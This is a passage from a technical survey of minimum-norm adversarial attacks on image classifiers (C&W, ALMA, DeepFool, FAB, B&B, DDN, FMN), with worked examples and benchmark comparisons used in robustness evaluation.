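Binary search over the radius requires a complete PGD run at every midpoint. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used 20 steps of 0.15ε at each radius, or 40 queries, to draw its curves of accuracy against radius. *AttackBench* divides 2,000 queries among ten search steps. Each radius gets 200 queries, enough for 100 PGD steps, whereas an attack at one fixed radius could use all 2,000 queries for 1,000 steps. Restarts, or separate runs for each wrong class, further multiply the number of queries.

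Failures of the attack also carry over to the search. A network that errs within some radius errs within every larger one, but PGD may find the error at one radius and miss it at another. If PGD had missed the error at 0.075 in the example, the search would have continued only between 0.075 and 0.08 and could not have reached the estimate of 0.0714. Much of the computation also goes to radii far from the answer, and each run discards the previous run's information about the direction of the nearest error. Scionis and colleagues avoid these repeated runs with a version of Auto-PGD that looks for the smallest successful radius within a single run.

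## Finding the smallest perturbation by penalties or by following the boundary

PGD can enforce its constraint with little computation because there is a simple formula for the nearest point in a ball. A minimum-norm attack has to end in the region where the classifier errs, and for a neural network there is no formula for the nearest point in that region. Penalty methods therefore drop the constraint and add a second term to the objective that is large while the classifier is still correct. Boundary methods approximate the decision boundary near the current point with a plane, use a formula to find the nearest point on that plane, and repeat this as the point moves.

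The L-BFGS attack was a penalty method in which Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's ℓ2 size and the cross-entropy for the target class. They chose the weight by line search, running a complete optimisation for each value. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the attack took more than 50 seconds per image on a laptop for one CIFAR-10 network.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

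Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the weighted sum but changed the loss, the optimiser and the way of keeping pixels valid. In its untargeted form, the ℓ2 version of their attack (C&W for short) solves

$$\min_{u}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\big(m(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\big), \qquad \delta_i = \tfrac12\big(\tanh u_i + 1\big) - x_i.$$

The original version targets a chosen class t. Instead of m, it uses the highest logit of any other class minus the logit of t.

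They chose this loss, the logit difference, from seven they tried. On MNIST with random target classes, it gave an average perturbation of 3.47, compared with 4.35 for cross-entropy. Three losses based on the network's probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of the images. They attribute these failures to using one weight c for the whole run. The target class has a tiny probability at the original image, so a loss based on that probability is almost flat there. In their tests, the average gradient of such a loss grew from 2⁻²⁰ at the original image to 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A weight large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large by the end. The logit difference avoids this problem because the target's logit changes almost linearly along the same path.

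The change of variables keeps every pixel valid without constraining the search over u, because the perturbed pixel ½(tanh uᵢ + 1) lies between 0 and 1 for any uᵢ. The search can therefore use Adam, an optimiser that carries information from one step to the next, without the disruption that clipping the pixels would cause. However, the substitution slows down pixels near the limits. A pixel with value v moves at a rate of 2v(1 − v) relative to u, which is 0.5 for mid-grey and about 0.02 at v = 0.99. For a pixel at exactly 0 or 1, u would be infinite, so the implementation in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes a constant that prevents overflow. In Carlini and Wagner's test, the substitution was no better than clipping after each step. The average perturbation was 3.47 with the substitution and 3.41 with clipping.

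The confidence constant κ sets how far past the boundary the second term keeps falling. With κ = 0, the term stops falling at the boundary, which suits measuring the minimum distance. With κ = 5, it keeps falling until the wrong class leads by 5, which gives a larger perturbation and a more confident error. Carlini and Wagner used high values of κ to test whether a defended network also misclassifies adversarial examples made for an undefended one.

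### How the weight trades size against success

In the linear example, the shortest way to the boundary is along −(0.6, 0.8), and moving a distance r that way lowers the margin from 0.5 to 0.5 − 5r. While the margin is positive, the objective is r² + c(0.5 − 5r), which is smallest at r = 2.5c. The exact minimisers are:

| Weight c | Size and margin with κ = 0 | Size and margin with κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
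| 0.015 | 0.0375, 0.3125 | 0.0375, 0.3125 |
| 0.03 | 0.075, 0.125 | 0.075, 0.125 |
| 0.04 | 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.1, 0 | 0.15, −0.25 |
| 0.08 | 0.1, 0 | 0.2, −0.5 |

When the weight is below 0.04, the attack keeps the perturbation too small to reach the boundary. Above 0.04, the result depends on κ. With κ = 0.5, larger weights produce perturbations that are larger than necessary, up to twice the true distance to the boundary.

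With κ = 0, a larger weight does no harm in the table, but it does on a real network. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but with larger perturbations. They attribute the larger perturbations to the first steps, which at a large c follow the direction that lowers the loss fastest, regardless of distance. That direction is the shortest route to the boundary in the linear example but usually not in a network, so the search can end at a more distant part of the boundary.

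For a linear classifier, the smallest weight c for which the attack succeeds is 2d₂(x)/‖w‖₂, which is 2 × 0.1/5 = 0.04 here. Multiplying the logits by 10 would reduce this weight to 0.004 without changing any decision. The right weight therefore depends on the network as well as the image. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values than ordinary ones.

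C&W therefore tries to find the smallest c that succeeds for each image. A common procedure, like the search over PGD's radius, doubles c until the attack succeeds and then bisects. On MNIST, the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best c's result in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

Each value of c requires a new optimisation. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values with 10,000 steps each. A step takes one forward and one backward pass, so this comes to 400,000 queries per image. Later evaluations usually try nine values. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) did this with 10,000 steps per value in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, and reported about 156,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image and a median perturbation of 0.40. With 1,000 steps, the median was the same with a tenth of the queries. More steps also didn't help on one MNIST network trained to have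 certified lower bounds, where the attack found adversarial examples for only 3% of the images.

*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests fixing the weight c to save time, but no single value can suit images whose best values of c differ by a factor of thousands. The learning rate also needs tuning.

Carlini and Wagner also built versions for ℓ0 and ℓ∞. The ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly and freezes the pixel that contributes least after each run. Penalising the ℓ∞ norm directly works badly because the norm depends only on the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.5 and 0.49, gradient descent reduces the first while the second grows, then does the reverse, and makes little progress. They replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ, which starts at 1 and is reduced by a tenth whenever all the changes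 are below it.

### Learning the weight during the run

An augmented Lagrangian method updates the weight as it goes instead of restarting for each value. Rony and colleagues adapted the idea in their attack ALMA, which minimises the distance plus a penalty P(h). The quantity h is the difference-of-logits ratio with its sign reversed, so that it is positive while the classifier is right. Rescaling the logits does not change h, so the best weight no longer depends on their scale. The penalty has two parameters, μ and ρ, and its slope acts as the current weight on misclassification:

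$$P'(h) = \begin{cases} \mu + 2\mu\rho h + \tfrac12\rho^2h^2 & h \ge 0,\\[2pt] \mu/(1-\rho h)^2 & h < 0. \end{cases}$$

ALMA changes μ at every step, whereas textbook versions first solve an inner problem almost to the end. In runs of 1,000 steps, the new μ is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the slope. Starting from μ = ρ = 1, a correctly classified point with h = 0.5 has a slope of 2.125, which raises μ to 1.11. A misclassified point with h = −0.5 has a slope of 0.44, which lowers μ to 0.94. Without the averaging, μ jumped to high values, and on one MNIST image this gave a final perturbation of 2.13 instead of 1.71. The other parameter, ρ, grows by 20% after any ten steps in which h has fallen by less than 5%, as long as the attack has found no error.

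This removed most of the computation. On CIFAR-10, ALMA reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.38 with 2,000 queries, compared with 0.40 for C&W with 156,000. On ImageNet, the median was 0.35 for ALMA and 0.57 for C&W. ALMA also found an adversarial example for every image on the MNIST network where C&W succeeded on 3% of them. The user still has to choose the length of the first step. The recommended value is about a tenth of the expected distance, so the user needs a rough estimate of that distance beforehand.

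Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, treat the perturbation and the weight as two players in a game. Their primal-dual gradient descent attack (PDGD) takes gradient steps on

$$\lambda_1\|\delta\| + \lambda_2\log\big(1+e^{m(x+\delta)}\big), \qquad \lambda_1+\lambda_2=1.$$

After each step, λ₂ increases if the classifier is still right and decreases if it is wrong. The logarithmic term keeps falling beyond the boundary, so a fixed λ₂ could make the perturbation larger than necessary, as in the column for κ = 0.5 above. Decreasing λ₂ lets the distance term shrink the perturbation again. The update of λ₂ depends on the classifier's actual decision, while the steps on δ use a smooth substitute, so the two players optimise different functions. The theory then gives only a weak kind of equilibrium and does not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

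PDGD needs a norm with a usable gradient. The proximal version, PDPGD, covers ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ by taking the gradient step on the loss alone and then applying the norm's proximal operator:

$$\mathrm{prox}_{t\|\cdot\|}(v) = \arg\min_u\ \|u\| + \frac{1}{2t}\|u-v\|_2^2.$$

This finds a point with a smaller norm that is still close to v. Under ℓ2 it shortens the whole perturbation by t, or to zero if it is shorter than t. Under ℓ1 it moves every entry towards zero by t. Under ℓ∞ it cuts the largest entries down to a common level, so with t = 0.1, entries of 0.5 and 0.49 both become 0.445. This avoids the oscillation that Carlini and Wagner encountered. Matyasko and Chau run 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, from each starting point. For each network, they choose the perturbation's learning rate from 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

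### DeepFool's step to the nearest plane

DeepFool has no weight to choose. At the current point x_k it approximates every logit by a linear function, so the boundary between the true class y and another class j becomes a plane. The distance to this plane follows from the dual-norm formula. The attack picks the nearest one and moves to it:

$$w_j = \nabla f_j(x_k) - \nabla f_y(x_k), \quad \ell = \arg\min_{j\ne y}\frac{|f_j(x_k)-f_y(x_k)|}{\|w_j\|_2}, \quad r_k = \frac{|f_\ell(x_k)-f_y(x_k)|}{\|w_\ell\|_2^2}\,w_\ell.$$

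In the linear example, the only plane is the true boundary, so one step gives the exact answer. For a network, the attack linearises again at each new point until the decision changes. For ℓ∞, the step becomes |f_ℓ − f_y|/‖w_ℓ‖₁ times the sign of w_ℓ, and the other ℓp norms with p > 1 have similar formulas.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the method as greedy and do not claim that it finds the minimum. A curved boundary shows why. Take the input (0, 0) and the margin

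$$m(x) = 1 - x_1 - x_2 - 2x_2^2.$$

The gradient at the input is (−1, −1), so DeepFool's first step goes to (0.5, 0.5), a distance of 0.71. The margin there is −0.5, so the point is misclassified and the search ends. The nearest point of the boundary is about (0.16, 0.44), which is 0.47 from the input. DeepFool overestimates the distance by about half because it stops at the first error it finds.

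DeepFool also finds larger perturbations than necessary on image networks. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner measured an average distance of 0.85 with DeepFool and 0.17 with their own attack, taking the easiest target class for each image. DeepFool's advantage is speed. On the network where L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds and found slightly smaller perturbations.

### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

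Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, use DeepFool's linear approximations of the decision boundary, but continue searching after the first misclassified point and bias the search towards the original input. Their attack, FAB, covers the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

FAB also respects the pixel limits when computing the nearest point on a plane, whereas DeepFool's projection ignores them and needs clipping afterwards. With the linear classifier and the input (0.05, 0.9), the unconstrained step leads to (−0.04, 0.78). Clipping gives (0, 0.78), where the margin is still 0.12. The nearest valid point on the plane is (0, 0.75), because the first pixel cannot go below 0 and the second must therefore decrease further. Finding this point takes about as much computation as sorting the pixels. If no valid point lies on the plane, FAB moves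 to the corner of the pixel box closest to the plane.

Each step projects both the current point x_k and the original input x onto the plane and mixes the results:

$$x_{k+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{proj}(x_k) + \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}(x), \qquad \alpha = \min\Big(\frac{a}{a+b},\ \alpha_{\max}\Big).$$

Here a and b are the distances x_k and x must move to reach the plane. Near the boundary, a is small and the step relies mostly on the current point, where the linear approximation is most accurate. The cap α_max, usually 0.1, limits the weight given to the original input. The full attack also extends both moves by a factor η, such as 1.05, to cross the boundary. Whenever it finds a misclassified point, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original input and continues from there.

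On the curved boundary, with η = 1 for simplicity, FAB also reaches (0.5, 0.5) first. It then retreats to (0.45, 0.45) and computes a new plane. The current point projects to (0.416, 0.353) and the original input to (0.159, 0.445), which is almost exactly the nearest boundary point. With α at its cap of 0.1, the mixture is (0.390, 0.363), which the classifier still gets wrong. The distance has fallen from 0.71 to 0.53, and the next step reduces it to 0.51. A larger cap would have been faster here, but where the boundary bends more sharply, a plane fitted at x_k is a poor guide to the boundary nearest to x. After the last step, FAB uses three more forward passes to search for a closer misclassified point on the line between the best result and the original input.

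FAB has no step size, and rescaling the logits does not affect it. Croce and Hein tested it on a CIFAR-10 network where large logits cause PGD on the cross-entropy loss to fail. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, they measured an accuracy of 0.3% under FAB and 90.2% under PGD. Rescaling the logits and improving the step size lowered the accuracy under PGD to 2.5%. In their ℓ∞ tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FAB with 100 restarts had the best average result, but it was not always reliable, and in one case it left accuracy 17 points higher than the strongest attack did.

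### Starting from an error

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, approach the boundary from the other side. Their method, which others call the Brendel and Bethge attack (B&B), starts from an input that the classifier already gets wrong. They use the closest image in the data set that the network assigns to a different class. A binary search of at most ten steps between this image and the original finds a point x̃ on the boundary. From there, each step s solves

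$$\min_s\ \|\tilde x+s-x\|_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla m(\tilde x)\cdot s = -m(\tilde x),\ \ \|s\|_2\le r,\ \ \tilde x+s\in[0,1]^d.$$

The first condition keeps the point on the linear approximation of the boundary. The second is the trust region, which limits the step to a length over which that approximation should hold. The attack works for the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

Suppose the attack in the linear example starts at (0.1, 0.6), where the margin is −0.3. The line from there to the original input at (0.5, 0.5) crosses the boundary at (0.25, 0.5625), which is 0.258 away from the original input. With a trust region of 0.1, the attack moves along the boundary in three steps, and the distance falls to 0.170, 0.107 and finally 0.1.

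Staying near the boundary helps when gradients are misleading around the original image. On Mądry's MNIST network, the median ℓ2 distance was 1.15 with this attack and 3.24 with C&W. On his CIFAR-10 network, where C&W already worked well, the medians were 0.72 and 0.75. The trust region is also easy to set. Making it a hundred times too large or too small worsened this attack's results by less than 15%, while a learning rate wrong by a factor of ten worsened C&W's by almost 50%.

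The starting point is a bigger concern because it determines which part of the boundary the search follows. Using one repetition instead of five, with a single trust-region setting, reduced performance by 15–19%, though PGD and C&W lost about as much. A targeted attack must also start from an image that the network assigns to the target class.

### Queries and settings

The attacks differ in what one step costs and in what the user has to set:

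| Attack | Norms | Passes per step | Main setting to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | ℓ2 | at least 1 forward, 1 backward | weight, by line search |
| C&W | ℓ2, with variants for ℓ0 and ℓ∞ | 1 forward, 1 backward | weight c for each image, learning rate |
| ALMA | ℓ1, ℓ2, measures of visual similarity | 1 forward, 1 backward | length of the first step |
| PDGD | ℓ2 | 1 forward, 1 backward | learning rate |
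| PDPGD | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 1 forward, 1 backward | learning rate |
| DeepFool | ℓ2, ℓ∞, others with p > 1 | 1 forward, 1 backward per class | overshoot, usually 2% |
| FAB | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 2 forward, 1 backward per class | α_max and η |
| B&B | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 1 forward, 1 backward | trust region, starting point |

Croce and Hein count one backward pass per step of FAB, but the attack needs the gradient of every logit to find the nearest plane. Rony and colleagues count ten for CIFAR-10's ten classes, which brings a step to 12 queries rather than 3. Computing every gradient is impractical with ImageNet's thousand classes, so Croce and Hein offer a targeted version that uses only the plane between the true class and one other class. This version needs a separate run for each target class.

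Query counts also omit the computation between passes, which is substantial for B&B. Brendel and colleagues found general-purpose solvers too slow and unstable for their step problem, so they wrote their own, which they say adds little to the running time. Matyasko and Chau disagree, and cut the attack from 1,000 steps to 100 on a reduced version of ImageNet because it required so much computation. Rony and colleagues left B&B out of their comparison because the official code kept crashing. DDN, from Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, and its successor FMN, from Pintor and colleagues, need neither a penalty weight nor such a solver, because they use PGD's simple projection and adjust the radius after every step.

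## Fast minimum-norm attacks that adjust the radius

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), which Rony and colleagues introduced in 2018, changes the radius after every gradient step. A single run improves both the direction and the length of the perturbation, so there is no need to repeat PGD at many radii.

### Decoupled Direction and Norm

DDN works under ℓ2. It starts at the original image with a radius ε₀ of 1, and each step computes

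$$\epsilon_k=\begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_{k-1} & \text{if the classifier errs on } x+\delta_{k-1},\\ (1+\gamma)\,\epsilon_{k-1} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad v=\delta_{k-1}+\alpha_k\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad \delta_k=\epsilon_k\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}.$$

Here g is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current point. The attack takes a step of length α along g, then rescales the whole perturbation to the new radius. With the usual γ of 0.05, the radius shrinks by 5% after a success and grows by 5% after a failure. The attack then clips the pixels to their valid range. At the end, it returns the smallest perturbation that caused an error.

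Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the distance term in a penalty method, and the length of its gradient varies widely. Neither property matters much in DDN, because it adjusts the radius based only on whether the classifier errs and divides the gradient by its length, ‖g‖₂.

Near the best point, the sphere of radius ε is tangent to the decision boundary. The gradient there is parallel to the perturbation, so further steps don't change the perturbation's direction, and the search moves back and forth across the boundary along one line. One reduction and one increase multiply the radius by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ², which is 0.9975 for γ = 0.05. The radius therefore shrinks by 0.25% every two steps, which makes the search much finer than single changes of 5% would allow.

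Rony and colleagues derived γ from the smallest change that a stored image allows. With 256 brightness levels, this is a change of one level in one pixel, which has size 1/255. Because they round the image to these levels at every step, the attack finds such a change if its radius can fall below 1.5/255. Shrinking the radius from 1 to below this value in 100 steps requires (1 − γ)¹⁰⁰ < 1.5/255, which gives a γ of about 0.05.

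They compared DDN with C&W and DeepFool on an undefended network for each of three data sets, using 1,000 images per set. C&W tried nine weights with up to 10,000 steps each. The table gives median ℓ2 distances, with the running time for all 1,000 images where they measured it:

| Data set | C&W | DeepFool | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.412 (857 s) | 2.291 | 1.451 (1.5 s) | 1.434 (15 s) |
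| CIFAR-10 | 0.145 (1,793 s) | 0.150 | 0.133 (4.7 s) | 0.132 (48 s) |
| ImageNet | 0.398 (35.5 hours) | 0.266 | 0.323 (10 minutes) | 0.319 (99 minutes) |

With 100 steps, DDN came within 3% of C&W's median perturbation norm on MNIST and beat it on the other two data sets. C&W did much worse when it was also limited to 100 steps. In a targeted test on MNIST, C&W with a fixed weight reached the hardest target class for 31.7% of the images, while DDN reached it for all of them.

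DeepFool had the lowest median on ImageNet, although it failed on 1.5% of the images and had a higher average than DDN with 1,000 steps. Rounding may explain part of DDN's higher median, since Rony and colleagues mention rounding only for DDN. Each of their ImageNet inputs has 268,203 values, so a perturbation of size 0.266 spread evenly over them would change each value by about an eighth of one brightness level, and rounding would erase it.

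DeepFool did much worse on Mądry's adversarially trained MNIST network, where its median perturbation norm was 5.29, compared with 2.11 for C&W and 1.90 for DDN. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, the network's accuracy was 93.1% under DeepFool and 69.9% under DDN. Taking the smallest perturbation from the three attacks for each image lowered accuracy to 67.3%, so DDN missed some adversarial examples that another attack found.

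DDN is also fast enough for adversarial training. Rony and colleagues ran 100 steps on every training image and limited the perturbation size to 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. The two trained networks later served as test cases for DDN's successor.

### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack, line by line

Pintor and colleagues extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ in the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN). It begins with δ = 0 and no recorded solution. Each of its K steps does the following:

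1. Compute the logit margin m and its gradient ∇m at the current point.
2. If the classifier errs there, compare the perturbation with the best one so far and keep the smaller.
3. Choose the new radius ε_k.
4. Move by α_k against the gradient, divided by its ℓ2 length: δ ← δ − α_k ∇m/‖∇m‖₂.
5. Project δ onto the ball of radius ε_k, then clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1.

The third line has three cases. Writing δ* for the best perturbation so far,

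$$\epsilon_k=\begin{cases}\|\delta_{k-1}\|_p+\dfrac{m}{\|\nabla m\|_q} & \text{correct, no error found yet},\\[8pt](1+\gamma_k)\,\epsilon_{k-1} & \text{correct, error found earlier},\\[4pt]\min\big((1-\gamma_k)\,\epsilon_{k-1},\ \|\delta^*\|_p\big) & \text{misclassified}.\end{cases}$$

The first case uses the dual-norm formula for a linear classifier to estimate the distance from the current point to the boundary, then adds this to the distance already covered. The radius can therefore reach the right order of magnitude in a step or two. After the first error, the true minimum distance is probably close to the current radius, so the radius then changes by small multiplicative steps. Taking the minimum in the last case prevents the attack from searching beyond a distance at which it has already succeeded. If the radius has grown to 0.125 and the best perturbation has size 0.117, a success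 sets the next radius to 0.117 rather than 0.119.

Both γ and the step size α fall along half a cosine wave:

$$\gamma_k=\gamma_K+\tfrac12(\gamma_0-\gamma_K)\Big(1+\cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\Big).$$

With γ₀ = 0.05 and γ_K = 0.0001, the radius changes by about 5% per step at first, 2.5% halfway through the run and 0.13% when the run is 90% complete. The large early changes let the attack move around the boundary, and the small late ones let the distance converge.

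The projections for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are the same as in PGD, while ℓ1 and ℓ0 need their own. The gradient step has a fixed ℓ2 length under every norm. A step of ℓ2 length 1, spread evenly over an MNIST image, changes each pixel by only about 0.04, so Pintor and colleagues start with step sizes between 10 and 1,000 under ℓ∞. Steps this long push the changes to most pixels past the limit, and the projection cuts them back to ±ε, so the result resembles a step along the sign of the gradient.

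FMN differs from DDN in these respects:

| | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | ℓ2 | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| Function behind the gradient | cross-entropy | logit margin |
| First radius | chosen by the user, usually 1 | dual-norm estimate |
| After the gradient step | rescales δ to length ε exactly | shortens δ only if it is longer than ε |
| Radius factor γ | constant | falls along a cosine |
| Starting point | original image | original image or a misclassified one |

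Pintor and colleagues consider the rescaling to be the main difference. Forcing every perturbation to full length restricts the search, which they say is especially harmful under the sparse norms. They chose the logit margin because it degrades less than cross-entropy when the network is very confident. Their attack can also start from a misclassified point and use a binary search to move towards the boundary, similar to how the Brendel and Bethge attack begins.

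### Four steps on a curved boundary

Take a classifier with two inputs whose margin around the original point is

$$m(\delta)=0.5-3\delta_1-4\delta_2+10\delta_2^2.$$

At δ = 0, the margin is 0.5 and the gradient is (−3, −4), which has length 5. The last term makes the boundary curved. For simplicity, we fix the step size at 0.1 and the radius factor at 0.05, and ignore the pixel limits.

The dual-norm estimate gives a first radius of 0.5/5 = 0.1, and the first step leads to (0.06, 0.08). If the margin were linear, this point would lie on the boundary, but the squared term leaves the margin at 0.064. The gradient is now (−3, −2.4), with length 3.84. The estimate adds 0.064/3.84 ≈ 0.017 to the distance, so the second radius is 0.117. A step of 0.1 then leads to (0.138, 0.142), and the projection shortens this to (0.081, 0.084), which the classifier misclassifies.

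From here on, the radius changes by 5% at a time:

| Step | Radius | Perturbation | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | (0.060, 0.080) | 0.064 | correct |
| 2 | 0.117 | (0.081, 0.084) | −0.008 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.111 | (0.082, 0.074) | 0.011 | correct |
| 4 | 0.116 | (0.088, 0.077) | −0.011 | wrong |

The nearest point of the boundary is about (0.087, 0.073), at a distance of 0.1136. After four steps, the best perturbation has size 0.1164, which is 2.4% too large. The direction has also improved. An attack that kept to its first direction, (0.6, 0.8), could not have found a perturbation smaller than 0.1177, the distance at which that direction crosses the boundary.

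With the same radii, DDN would visit the same four points. Every step here reaches or passes the edge of the ball, so rescaling and projection have the same effect, and with two classes the gradients of cross-entropy and the margin give the same direction. But DDN's radii would differ, because it starts from 1 and would need more than 40 reductions of 5% to reach 0.114.

### The original trial

Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on seven networks with 1,000 test images each. Four networks classify MNIST digits. M1 is undefended, M2 is Mądry's adversarially trained network, M3 is the network Rony and colleagues trained with DDN, and M4 was trained to make its ℓ∞ robustness provable. The other three classify CIFAR-10 images. C1 is Mądry's network, C2 was adversarially trained on both labelled and unlabelled images, and C3, like M3, was trained with DDN.

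The competing attacks were C&W, DDN, B&B and FAB. Each run had at least 1,000 queries, counting only forward passes. If backward passes are counted too, FMN's 1,000 steps take 2,000 queries, while FAB's 500 steps take about 6,000 on CIFAR-10 because FAB needs a gradient for every class. Counting only forward passes therefore favoured FAB over FMN.

They tuned the attacks in two ways. In per-image tuning, which measures what an attack can achieve, they ran each attack 10 to 16 times on every image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the smallest perturbation. In per-dataset tuning, they used the single best configuration for all images, which is closer to what an evaluator would do in practice.

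The table shows median distances for untargeted attacks, including the cases with the largest disagreements. The first number in each cell comes from per-image tuning and the second from per-dataset tuning.

| Network and norm | FAB | C&W | B&B | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2, ℓ2 | 1.36 / 1.59 | 4.22 / 5.15 | 1.34 / 1.82 | 1.71 / 2.01 | 1.23 / 1.42 |
| M4, ℓ2 | 2.97 / 16.30 | no median | 1.61 / 4.57 | 0.79 / 1.15 | 0.94 / 1.56 |
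| C1, ℓ2 | 0.66 / 0.77 | 0.67 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.67 |
| M2, ℓ1 | 3.08 / 225.7 | – | 5.81 / 49.83 | – | 2.95 / 4.18 |
| M4, ℓ1 | 109.4 / 312.3 | – | 5.44 / 46.99 | – | 1.96 / 4.99 |
| M4, ℓ0 | – | – | 94 / 145 | – | 5 / 15 |
| M2, ℓ∞ | 0.337 / 0.365 | – | 0.330 / 0.336 | – | 0.339 / 0.357 |
| C1, ℓ∞ | 0.033 / 0.038 | – | 0.032 / 0.044 | – | 0.032 / 0.034 |

With per-image tuning, FMN had the smallest median, alone or tied, in 23 of the 28 untargeted combinations of network and norm. Its advantage was greatest under ℓ1, where it did best on all seven networks. On C1, the attacks gave nearly the same results under ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

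An evaluator using only C&W would have put M2's median ℓ2 distance at 4.22, more than three times the 1.23 that FMN found. Some of this gap comes from the trial's small budget of 250 C&W steps for each weight. Rony and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps for each weight and measured 2.11 on Mądry's MNIST network. That is still 70% above FMN's figure because this network's gradients mislead ℓ2 attacks.

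FMN's figure for M2 is also larger than the median of 1.15 that Brendel and colleagues had measured on Mądry's network with B&B. Some of FMN's success may come from its starting points, because half of its runs on each image began from a misclassified image, an option DDN did not have.

The ℓ0 result for M4 can be used to check the ℓ1 results. FMN fooled this network on half of the images by changing at most five pixels. Since no pixel can change by more than 1, these perturbations have an ℓ1 size of at most 5. The true median ℓ1 distance therefore cannot exceed 5, so the medians of 109.4 for FAB and 5.44 for B&B are both too high, regardless of how well FMN's ℓ1 attack works.

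FMN did worse in five of the 28 comparisons. DDN was better on M4 under ℓ2, and B&B was better on M2 and M4 under ℓ∞ and on M2 and C3 under ℓ0. Most of the differences were small, such as 0.339 for FMN against 0.330 for B&B on M2 under ℓ∞, and nine pixels against eight under ℓ0. The gap was wider when the attacks had to reach a chosen class, with medians of 0.389 for FMN and 0.355 for B&B on M2 under ℓ∞. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hinder FMN's first steps on such networks. To fix this, they propose averaging gradients over randomly perturbed copies of the input.

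Per-dataset tuning widened FMN's lead because it worsened the other attacks' results more. On M2 under ℓ1, FAB's median rose from 3.08 to 225.7 and B&B's from 5.81 to 49.83, while FMN's rose from 2.95 to 4.18. But FMN also depends on its settings. Its median for M4 more than doubled under ℓ1 and tripled under ℓ0, and an evaluator could not notice this without trying other settings. DDN, which has fewer settings, had a smaller ℓ2 median than FMN on M1, M4 and C1 in this comparison.

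Even good attacks on the same image can end in different wrong classes. Pintor and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship that most attacks made the classifier label as an aeroplane. FMN used a much smaller perturbation to make the classifier label it as a dog.

### Speed and the comparison with PGD

FMN's steps take little computation because they use simple formulas for projection. On C1 under ℓ∞, a query took 25 milliseconds with FMN, 61 with B&B and 85 with FAB. Under ℓ2, FMN, DDN, C&W and B&B took between 24 and 27 milliseconds per query, and only FAB was much slower.

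Pintor and colleagues also counted how many queries an attack needs to come within 10% of the result it reaches after 1,000. On C1 under ℓ1, the counts were 48 for FMN, 124 for FAB and 674 for B&B. Under ℓ∞, FMN needed 22 or fewer on all seven networks. It was much slower on the two difficult MNIST networks under ℓ1, with 363 queries on M2 and 631 on M4. An attack that settles quickly on a poor solution also gets a low count. For example, B&B needed 24 queries on M2 under ℓ2, compared with 94 for FMN, but its final median was higher.

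A further test compared FMN with PGD on two undefended ImageNet networks, ResNet18 and VGG16. Both attacks had 1,000 queries per image. Pintor and colleagues tuned them on 20 images and tested them on 1,000 others. The success rates at one radius per norm were:

| Norm and radius | ResNet18, PGD | ResNet18, FMN | VGG16, PGD | VGG16, FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, 1.0 | 31.4% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 39.8% |
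| ℓ2, 0.15 | 61.7% | 65.8% | 61.4% | 66.2% |
| ℓ∞, 0.0004 | 51.0% | 55.2% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

FMN's better result is surprising because PGD was given the radius in advance, while FMN was not and also spends steps at other radii. But the ℓ∞ comparison may be unfair to PGD. The smallest PGD step size tested was 0.001, while each pixel's allowed interval is only 0.0008 wide. If PGD used sign steps, every step would have been large enough to cross the whole interval. These results show that a minimum-norm attack can compete with a basic version of PGD, but Auto-PGD is a harder test.

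On defended networks, the robust accuracies measured with FMN mostly agreed with the best earlier evaluations. The exception was C3, where FMN gave a robust accuracy of 65.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 66.4% in the best earlier evaluation. With only 1,000 test images, a difference of 0.9 points is within sampling error.

### HO-FMN: searching over losses and step schedules

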